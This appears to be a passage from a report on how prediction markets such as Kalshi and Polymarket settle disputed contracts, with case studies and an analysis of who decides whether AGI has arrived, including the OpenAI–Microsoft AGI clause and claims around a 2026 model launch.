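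Other scores can also disagree with each other. Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks, Astra only matched the model it replaced and finished five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two people who bet on different models as "the most capable model" could each cite a respectable ranking that supports their choice.

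The parties can choose a score closer to what they care about, such as success on the kind of work they do, while keeping the table, setting and time fixed. They can also require a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 had 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4. If those errors are independent, there was roughly a one in four chance that Opus was the more popular model. Arena already publishes each model's range of plausible ranks, so a market could split the payout among all the models that might be first. Traders would win less in close months, but nobody would lose a whole stake over a two-point difference.

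## Markets that settle by staff ruling or token vote

A leaderboard can settle which model people prefer, but someone has to read the rules and judge the evidence to settle whether a company has released a model or a president has worn a suit. Staff decide at Kalshi and, according to Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, on Polymarket's US site. On Polymarket's international site, anyone may propose an answer, and if others keep challenging it, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote.

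### How Kalshi's staff decide

Kalshi names a source for every contract, such as a sports league or a government statistics office, and files the terms with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator. Once a contract expires, staff apply the rules to what the source has published. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* gives settlement times of one hour to more than twelve hours, depending mostly on when the source reports. Traders can file a "Request to Settle", but staff don't have to act on it.

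Kalshi can send harder cases to its board's Outcome Review Committee "at its sole discretion", according to one of its contracts. If Kalshi decides it can't resolve the outcome, Rule 6.3(c) lets it pay both sides at the last traded price. A trader who disagrees can email support or complain on Discord, but has no formal appeal.

Kalshi has corrected mistakes, though not always promptly. In January 2026 it wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. People who had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games got their stakes back but no winnings, although the team had won 12. Kalshi paid them in full after a journalist's coverage drew over a million views. A mistake in an obscure market might not get that much attention.

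The Attorney General of Massachusetts complained that Kalshi writes the rules, decides the outcome and has no independent intermediary. That is true, but Kalshi's traders bet against each other, so whichever way the company rules, it doesn't win the losers' money. It has more reason to resist admitting a mistake afterwards than to favor one side in the original ruling, because it may have to pay for the correction itself.

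### How a Polymarket question reaches a vote

Blockchain markets need an *oracle*, a mechanism that tells the contract what happened in the world. Polymarket's oracle for most questions is UMA, whose procedure has five steps under the current rules from Polymarket:

1. **Proposal.** Anyone may propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. **Challenge.** For two hours, anyone may dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
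3. **Second proposal.** The first challenge restarts the process, with a new proposal and a new challenge period.
4. **Debate.** If somebody challenges the second proposal too, people submit evidence in UMA's Discord channels for 24 to 48 hours.
5. **Vote.** UMA holders vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed question takes four to six days in total. Voters can choose Yes, No, "Unknown / 50-50" or "Too Early", according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*

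This is a *token vote*, in which a person's influence depends on how much cryptocurrency they have committed. NexusFi's *Polymarket UMA Oracle Deep Dive* explains that voters first lock up, or "stake", their tokens. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so nobody can copy earlier votes. Those who vote for the losing answer, or don't vote, forfeit tokens to those who vote for the winning one. Withdrawing a stake takes seven days, which makes it harder to swing a vote and sell before the price falls.

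The bonds are meant to discourage careless proposals and challenges, but they affect small and large traders differently. A challenger who wins a vote gets the bond back plus half of the proposer's, a gain of $375. One who loses forfeits $750. If winning would also save a position worth *V* dollars, a challenge pays on average when its chance of success exceeds

750 / (1,125 + *V*)

Someone with no position in the market needs a 67% chance of winning a challenge to break even. A trader with $200 at stake needs a 57% chance, and one with $10,000 at stake needs only 7%. A small trader may therefore leave a wrong answer unchallenged, while a large one has reason to challenge answers that are probably right.

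A proposer can lose money even on a correct result. In July 2025 a trader proposed results for a NASCAR race one minute after Denny Hamlin crossed the line first. The market had a contract for each of 40 drivers, so the bonds came to $30,000, three times the size of the market. Other users challenged all 40 proposals because the trader hadn't waited for the inspection after the race. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports that NASCAR had confirmed Hamlin's win a minute before the challenges, and that UMA's documentation didn't require anyone to wait. Voters still chose "Too Early", which cost the proposer about $30,000. A baseball market that month, by contrast, paid out on the wrong team because of a technical fault and because nobody challenged the answer in time.

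Polymarket can also publish "additional context" after trading has begun. Under its rules, a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent, and voters should consider it. Voters nearly always follow these clarifications. Shepstone cites an analysis that found they had never overturned one, although *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds* reports that UMA had ruled in ways Polymarket disagreed with. Polymarket's staff therefore have a lot of influence over the result, even though the platform doesn't have a vote.

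### Why voters should agree on the truth, and why they might not

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they expected the other person to choose it too. An answer that people converge on in this way is called a Schelling point. UMA's designers assume that the correct answer is a Schelling point for voters, who need to coordinate but can't see each other's votes, because it is the obvious choice.

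If someone buys a lot of tokens and votes for a false answer, honest voters have a reason to vote because they can collect the attacker's forfeited tokens. The token also loses value if people stop trusting the oracle. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes both incentives, but compares the result to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win a prize for picking the faces that most other readers pick, so they stop asking which faces are prettiest.

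Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the right answer is Yes, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most tokens will vote No. If the reward for joining the majority equals the penalty for opposing it, the voter can expect to earn more by voting No. The voter's own view of the evidence is useful for earning the reward only if it helps predict how others will vote. Voters can still make that prediction when votes are sealed, because they have spent a day or two reading each other's arguments on Discord and have all seen Polymarket's clarification.

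The fall in the token's value after a bad ruling is also a weak deterrent, because all the holders share the loss. UMA's tokens were worth about $44 million in total in February 2026. If a bad ruling cut that by 10%, somebody with 1% of the tokens would lose $44,000. They could still profit by voting for the wrong answer if it won them a $200,000 bet.

### What it would cost to buy a vote

Shepstone estimates that buying 51% of all UMA tokens would have cost about $22 million in early 2026, when Polymarket held about $330 million of traders' money. Both figures need adjusting.

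Most tokens don't vote, so an attacker could win with less than 51% of the supply. According to NexusFi, 18 to 20 million tokens are usually staked. If about 90 million were in circulation, each was worth about 49 cents. To outvote 20 million honest tokens, an attacker would have to buy slightly more than 20 million, for about $9.8 million. Buying more than a fifth of the supply would push the price up, so the actual cost would be higher. But the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards, so the attack would cost only the value the tokens lost, plus any penalties. If the tokens lost half their value, that would be $4.9 million before penalties.

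The attacker also couldn't win the whole $330 million, which was spread over many markets. If *n* is the number of shares the attacker holds in the wrong answer, and *q* is the average price paid, the profit is

*n*(1 − *q*)

At 10 cents a share, the attacker would need about 5.4 million shares to cover a loss of $4.9 million, and other traders would have to sell that many. Trading volume doesn't show how many shares are for sale, because it counts the same share every time someone resells it. An outsider who bought the tokens just to steal from one market of ordinary size would probably lose money. The attack becomes more attractive if one vote decides a very large market, or if the attacker can win several markets before the token price collapses.

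Existing holders are a more serious threat because they don't have to buy any tokens. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that the ten largest wallets have more than half the voting power in most disputes. Those holders would still have to act together. Assuming half the usual vote is 10 million tokens, they would lose about $2.5 million in total if the token price halved, and much less if one more disputed ruling barely affected the price.

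### Five disputes and what went wrong

| Main failure | Question | Traded | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague word | Will Zelensky wear a suit before July 2025? | Polymarket, $242 million | No |
| Vague word | Will Cardi B perform at the 2026 Super Bowl? | Kalshi, $47.3 million on all performers; Polymarket, over $10 million | Kalshi paid both sides; Polymarket said Yes |
| Late evidence | Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026? | Polymarket, over $60 million | No |
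| Preliminary data | How many people watched the 2025 Oscars? | Kalshi | The first published figure |
| Interested voters | Will Ukraine agree to the US mineral deal before April 2025? | Polymarket, $7 million | Yes |

### Vague words

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war was over. On 25 June 2025 he appeared in an outfit that the BBC and the New York Post called a suit. UMA voters were supposed to follow the consensus of credible reporting, but in May they had ruled that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. On 1 July someone proposed settling the market as Yes. The proposal was challenged, and after nine days of disputes the answer was No. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

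Traders on the losing side accused large UMA holders of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* found no proof of it. More than 57% of the trading, at least $138 million, took place in the last six days, when the market should already have settled. By then traders had seen the outfit and were guessing how the voters would rule. "No" was defensible because it followed the ruling in May. The worse mistake was leaving "suit" undefined after an earlier dispute about the same word.

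Kalshi had defined "performing" more carefully for its market on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. Under its rules, dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument didn't count. Cardi B joined the show, where she danced and seemed to mouth the lyrics but had no microphone, according to the law firm Steptoe. Kalshi settled at the last traded price under Rule 6.3(c), paying 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share. Polymarket counted her presence as a performance and paid Yes in full. One Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700.

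The different rulings were especially costly for anyone who thought the two markets were the same. Suppose a trader had bought Yes on Kalshi for 40 cents and No on Polymarket for 50. The trader would have expected one of the two to pay a dollar, for a safe profit of 10 cents. Instead, Kalshi would have paid 26 cents and Polymarket nothing, for a loss of 64 cents.

Paying both sides at the last price is a reasonable compromise when the rules don't settle the question, but it differs from voiding the market, because anyone who had bought Yes at 10 cents more than doubled their money. If trading continues after the event, the last price also depends on what traders expect the platform to decide, and someone with a large position could try to move it.

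A definition can also move the ambiguity to another word. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as a military offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. In January 2026, US forces captured President Maduro, and the US announced that it would "run the country", a claim it later softened. The market resolved No because the operation didn't seem aimed at holding territory. Traders then had to argue about what the US government intended, which is harder to observe than troops crossing a border. A $345 million market on peace with Iran had a similar problem in June, when the two countries announced an interim agreement. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported that the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities.

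### Evidence that arrives late or changes

Traders on Polymarket bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a great deal of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy announced that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Two people proposed settling the market as No, and both proposals were challenged. Before the vote, Polymarket published a notice saying that the sale had not been confirmed within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify". On 3 June the voters settled on No.

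According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), one trader had put $19,610 on Yes at about 11 cents a share and stood to receive roughly $200,000. Two other traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in New York on 3 July. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and seek the $1 per share that a Yes outcome would have paid. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports their claims that the rules named Strategy's own information as the primary source and that Polymarket changed the question from whether a sale happened to whether anyone had confirmed it.

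The traders seem to have the better argument, because the question's title was about the sale, and the company that made the sale provided proof one day after the deadline. Closing the evidence at the deadline is still defensible, because a market might otherwise have to wait months for a company's accounts.

AI questions are very likely to have this problem, because companies often announce results long after they obtain them. A lab might build a system in December 2027 that does everything in the Marcus–Brundage bet but not reveal it until February 2028. A question can avoid the dispute by setting two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for the evidence.

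The Oscars dispute was about which figure counted when the evidence changed. Under Kalshi's rules, the market on the 2025 ceremony's audience would settle when a major news source published the number. The New York Times published a figure within minutes, without saying that it was preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first figure because that article had met the letter of the rules, so traders who had predicted the correct number got nothing.

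Kalshi's reading was consistent and prevents endless revisions, but it rewarded people for predicting an error. The rules could have specified the first figure that the broadcaster marked as final. Kalshi's market on the best coding model avoids this problem because later revisions to the scores don't count.

Someone can even falsify the source a market relies on. One Polymarket question asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the resolution, the institute's map falsely showed Russian forces in the town. The market resolved Yes, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change "unapproved" and dismissed an employee. Anyone who can edit a leaderboard could manipulate an AI market in the same way. Requiring a result to stay on the leaderboard for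 a week before the market resolves would make this much harder.

### Voters with money on the answer

In February 2025 the US and Ukraine appeared to have reached a deal over Ukrainian minerals. UMA voters decided that this wasn't a full agreement, and the apparent deal then collapsed. In March, people who held Yes shares tried again. According to Astral Codex Ten, they waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and then filled the discussion with arguments that the February agreement had counted. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee said that the answer should be No. It was too late for voters to switch, so Polymarket changed its position to Yes, and 99% of the vote was for Yes.

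Other explanations focus on a single large holder. Shepstone reports that one person used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* holds that person mainly responsible. The two explanations are compatible. A quarter of the votes can't produce a 99% majority, so most of the other voters must also have voted Yes, either because the arguments persuaded them or because they expected Yes to win. Polymarket called the case unprecedented but gave no refunds.

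This is the clearest failure of the five, because no deal existed on any ordinary reading. It also shows that the calculation of an attacker's costs is incomplete, because the holder only had to help make the wrong answer look like the winner, not outvote everyone else.

Voters often have money on the questions they decide. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. The second figure doesn't show that these voters changed the result, since it would count even a voter with very few tokens. DL News had earlier found that prominent members of a trading chatroom had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost on them. Their record looks suspicious, but skill at predicting how voters will rule would produce the same one.

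UMA.rocks, a group of voters, removed a prominent member known as "Scout" in 2026 over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to voting on markets while betting on them, but defended the practice, telling the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest" and "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout is partly right, because somebody with no stake has little reason to research a question about Ukrainian minerals. Courts deal with the same problem by paying judges and making them withdraw from cases in which they have an interest. Polymarket can't easily make conflicted voters withdraw while wallets are anonymous, because one person can trade from one wallet and vote from another.

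### Whether a limited launch counts as a release

Polymarket once had to settle a question about its own product that closely resembles the question of whether an AI company has released a model. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether its US site would go "live" before the end of 2025. In November the company opened the site to a small group of testers. The facts were hardly in doubt, because Polymarket knew exactly who could use the site, but traders disagreed about whether this counted as "live". In early December the question went to a vote of token holders, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

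The word "released" would cause the same trouble. A company might give a model to 200 testers on 20 December, offer it to a tenth of its subscribers on 30 December and open it to everybody on 5 January. A market on whether the model was released by the end of the year could reasonably settle either way. A clearer question would count a model as released when any adult in the US can pay for it and use it the same day, without an invitation. The question should also specify whether a preview counts, and whether a new version of an older model is a new model. Markets on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI depend on an even vaguer term.

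Traders would be guessing how a few employees interpret "released" with Kalshi, or how voters expect other voters to interpret it with UMA. Neither the employees nor the voters have any particular knowledge of AI, but either group could judge a question that depends only on whether the public can buy something.

### How rare disputes are

Astral Codex Ten defends both platforms by arguing that they settle so many markets that a few are bound to go wrong. Early in 2026, Polymarket resolved about a thousand a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. Of the famous disputes, it counts only the mineral deal as a real breakdown of the oracle and the rest as honest arguments about ambiguous rules.

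The exact dispute rate is unclear. Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of contracts lead to disputes, according to Webull, while Shepstone reports that about 1.5% of markets reach a vote. By mid-May 2026, the platform had already had more than 1,150 disputes that year, more than in all of 2025. If 0.2% of contracts led to disputes, there were over half a million contracts in that period, far more than a thousand markets a month. One market can contain dozens of contracts, as the NASCAR race did. The total may also include contracts on short-term price movements, which Polymarket settles automatically from a price feed without a vote.

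Disputes look less rare when measured by money rather than by number of contracts. Market Briefs reports that disputes covered close to 2,000 contracts and roughly $5 billion in a year. The Block reports that Polymarket's main site had its record month in June 2026, at $10.7 billion. Even if every month had matched that record, $5 billion would be about 4% of the year's trading, assuming both figures measure volume. That is 20 times the share that Polymarket gave for contracts. Large markets attract more disputes, which makes sense because a $750 bond is small for someone who might lose $200,000.

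The overall dispute rate is also a poor guide to AI questions, because it includes sports and price markets, most of which have an answer that nobody would contest. A question about whether a system "understands" a film is more like the one about the suit, so it must be much more likely than average to be disputed.

### Regulators and reforms in 2026

The CFTC has shown little interest in deciding what words like "perform" mean. After the complaint about Cardi B, it stressed that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks, which the agency doesn't write. Steptoe advised exchanges to define their terms, rank their sources in advance, limit their own discretion and test each contract against odd cases before trading opens. It also recommended requiring individual arbitration, which would protect exchanges from class actions but might make it harder for traders to challenge a ruling together.

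The CFTC did step in when Kalshi planned to close contracts early. Kalshi had responded to a Michigan court's temporary order of 29 June with an emergency rule forcing the sale of some Michigan residents' contracts. *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (CFTC, 2026) blocked the rule and required Kalshi to honour the trades. Traders can therefore expect some protection if an exchange cancels their bets, but much less if it interprets a word in a way they dislike.

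Kalshi also changed its own rules in March, adding a procedure for deaths to Rule 6.3 after a backlash over a market on Iran. If the main subject of a contract dies, Kalshi may settle at the last price before the death, and the Outcome Review Committee can set a fair value if necessary, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Kalshi's contracts on US elections have a clearer rule than "credible reporting". They name eight news organisations and allow early settlement if at least four have declared the same winner and none has contradicted them, as a Kalshi contract specifies. A market on an AI model's release could use a similar list.

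Polymarket's founder, Coplan, has called its dispute process "messy" and said that improvements are coming. A rival, Hyperliquid, launched markets in May without a token vote. Software reads a source chosen in advance and settles each contract as yes or no. This removes voters with a stake in the outcome and works well for a price or a leaderboard position, but someone would still have to define a term like "suit".

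Polymarket's two-challenge procedure was still in use in December 2026. On 6 December, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that traders had twice challenged a Yes answer to the question of whether wallets belonging to bitcoin's anonymous creator had become active. The rules relied on a company called Arkham to identify those wallets.

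## Who decides that AGI has arrived

The token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes have had to decide what clothing counts as a suit. "AGI" is a much vaguer term, yet it had legal force for almost seven years under a clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, one of its main investors. Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI never invoked the clause, but the two companies kept changing the terms until they removed it in April 2026.

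| Terms | Who would decide | Standard | Who gained from the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 deal | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Apparently the charter's definition | OpenAI, which could end Microsoft's rights by its own decision |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Not reported | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft, which kept its rights until OpenAI could repay investors in full |
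| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Unpublished | Microsoft got a check on OpenAI and longer rights; OpenAI could still end some obligations early |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Fixed dates | Microsoft got payments that AGI can't end; OpenAI got a cap on them |

### The board and the $100 billion test

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The newsletter Enlightened Spectator reports that OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft invested at least $13 billion under agreements with this clause.

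This gave the decision to the side that stood to gain from it. In the board's defence, its job was to protect OpenAI's mission, and the clause was meant to keep a very powerful technology out of purely commercial hands. But the charter's definition would have given the board a lot of discretion. If a system outperforms people at all office work but no physical work, whether that counts as "most" work depends on whether the board measures work by jobs, hours or wages. The definition also doesn't mention cost, so a system that does an accountant's job for $10,000 an hour might qualify.

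The 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with a profit threshold. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The companies hadn't disclosed the threshold.

The profit test protected Microsoft well, but it is a strange measure of intelligence, because a moderately clever system could pass it with a billion paying customers and strong competition could keep a brilliant one from passing. It is also less precise than it looks, because it reportedly concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would have had to forecast. The reported wording also sets no time limit, and a system that earned $10 billion a year would take ten years to reach the total.

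### Musk's request to a court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, wanted a court to decide instead. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco and asked for a ruling that GPT-4, then its best public model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He argued that OpenAI's new board was ill-equipped to make the decision independently. He also cited a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers suggested that GPT-4 could be seen as an early, though still incomplete, version of AGI.

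A judge would have needed a definition of AGI before looking at any evidence. The charter was the obvious source, but if the report about the 2023 agreement is correct, the contract had its own definition, which required $100 billion in profits, and GPT-4 was nowhere near that. Musk also wasn't a party to the contract he wanted the court to interpret.

No court ruled on the request. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August. The claims that went to trial in 2026 were about whether OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which Musk gave it money. OpenAI's mission mentions AGI, but the jury didn't have to decide whether any model qualified.

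### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Only OpenAI could start the process. The announcement included no provision for Microsoft to request a ruling or for the panel to issue one unprompted.

If the panel verified a declaration, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, although it would have longer to make the payments. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, including its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030. But its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, would last through 2032 regardless. Microsoft would therefore have lost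 much less from the panel's ruling than from a declaration under the original clause.

Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI. For each dollar that OpenAI no longer had to share, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of income, while its stake might have gained about 27 cents in value. It would still have been about 73 cents worse off, so it had good reason to hope the panel would say no.

The companies never published who would sit on the panel, how many members it would have or who would appoint them. They also didn't publish what test the members would apply, what evidence they would see, whether they had to be unanimous, or how soon OpenAI could try again after a rejection. The word "independent" needed a definition too, because many of the people best qualified to judge a leading AI model have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or advise a competitor. In February 2026 the companies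 said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they didn't say whether the definition was still the $100 billion test.

Two months later, new terms left the panel with nothing to decide. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI hadn't declared AGI by then, so the panel never had a declaration to verify.

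OpenAI gave simplicity and predictability as its reasons. An example shows why predictability might be worth paying for. Suppose the revenue share is $5 billion a year for five years, and each year there is a 20% chance that a panel ends it. Expected payments are then

5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ $17 billion

instead of $25 billion. If the annual chance is only 5%, expected payments are about $23 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how much the contract's value could depend on the opinion of an unnamed panel.

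The clause was probably dropped mainly because a declaration of AGI could have led to a court fight. The losing side would have had billions of dollars at stake and a vague word to argue about. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have struggled to value a company whose debts to Microsoft depended on how a court ruled. Disagreement about the odds wouldn't by itself have been a reason to drop the clause, since an optimist at OpenAI and a sceptic at Microsoft could both have thought it favoured them. The cap may be what OpenAI received for giving up the chance to stop paying early.

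### The claims of September 2026

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its executives could talk about AGI without affecting the Microsoft contract. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler thought AGI had become a marketing term.

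Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used almost the same words on a podcast shortly before the launch, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI was a marketing term but thought it mattered to OpenAI, because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

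The boldest claim came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang had already declared AGI twice, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post included no definition. Gary Marcus accused him of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

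Investors also judge whether AGI has arrived, and executives can't decide for them. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post, while those of CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good test. He prefers real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to produce growth of 10%, real rates should be near 10% too. Real rates are not near that level, and Astra hardly changed them.

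This is good evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth, but weaker evidence about what Astra can do. A system could match people at every mental task and still affect growth slowly, because companies take years to reorganise. Investors can also be wrong about AI, as most forecasters have been.

### Whether OpenAI has announced AGI

Polymarket has a question on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. This seems easier to settle than whether a system *is* AGI, because nobody has to test anything. The question resolves yes if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company announces" in time that OpenAI has built an AGI. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a listing that grades the clarity of market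 rules, gave the question a C because the rules don't establish which source takes precedence if they conflict.

Brockman's remarks could easily produce that conflict.

The argument for yes is that Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at a briefing the company held to launch a product. Apart from Altman, it is hard to think of a more official representative. To announce something is to make it known publicly, and Brockman told a room full of journalists, "I think we're there." The rule accepts an announcement by either OpenAI or a representative, so traders can't insist on a press release. Some of the press also treated his words as an announcement, including The Next Web, which ran the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

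The argument against treating Brockman's statement as a formal declaration of AGI is that he was giving his opinion. He said he was speaking "for me personally", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter gave him the chance to make a formal declaration, he didn't take it. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) distinguishes claiming that an era has begun from claiming that OpenAI tested for AGI and Astra passed. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't mention AGI.

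Brockman wasn't sure which model he meant. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's AGI threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

"No" seems the better answer, though the case is close. Brockman clearly counts as a representative, so the answer depends on the word "announces", and stating a personal belief while inviting disagreement falls short of announcing. If he had left out "personally" and answered the reporter with "yes", the market should have resolved yes, even if OpenAI's website never mentioned AGI and Altman still thought the word meaningless.

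The last documented price is from June, three months before these events, when traders put the chance at about 12%. Struct counted 504 traders and $78,000 in volume. No published record shows how the price moved after Brockman's remarks, whether anyone proposed an answer, or whether the question went to UMA's token holders. Unless the token holders have settled it early, the market runs until the end of December. Anyone who saw at least a one in four chance that Brockman's words would count should have been willing to pay 25 cents for a yes share, about twice the June price.

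An earlier Manifold market, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, resolved no the day after GPT-5 came out. Its rule was slightly better because it explicitly counted "statements from key executives", but it left unclear whether an executive's personal opinion would be enough. A clearer rule would require a statement that a named model is AGI, either on OpenAI's website or from its chief executive speaking for the company.

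However the question is worded, a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI measures what the company says rather than what its models can do. OpenAI can make the answer yes by publishing one sentence, and anyone who knows what it plans to publish has an advantage. The removal of the Microsoft clause made such an announcement easier, since OpenAI no longer has to convince a panel, but it also removed one of the main incentives to make one.

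### Which definitions Astra meets

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which lists a conference and a journal on AGI among its activities, checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified one. Nobody had tried many of the proposed tests on Astra. The table combines some of the society's evidence with other evidence from the weeks after the launch.

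| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models only | Probably, in short conversations |
| Lovelace Test: create something its designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models only | Unclear |
| Learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Yes, for these games |
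| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
| Create a billion-dollar company | No known example | Not shown |
| Pass eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | No full attempt | Not shown |
| Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | No test of Astra | Not shown |

Astra's best result is on learning, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Walsh pointed out that ARC Prize's games measure only one part of intelligence. He was confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

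The evidence is weakest on OpenAI's own definition of AGI. The company left GDPval, its benchmark for economically valuable work, out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly. The other work benchmarks don't settle the matter either, because a score of 41.4% could be above or below what a skilled person would get.

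Reliability is a better reason for doubt. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate from an accountant. The same article describes an AI system that ran a San Francisco shop. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

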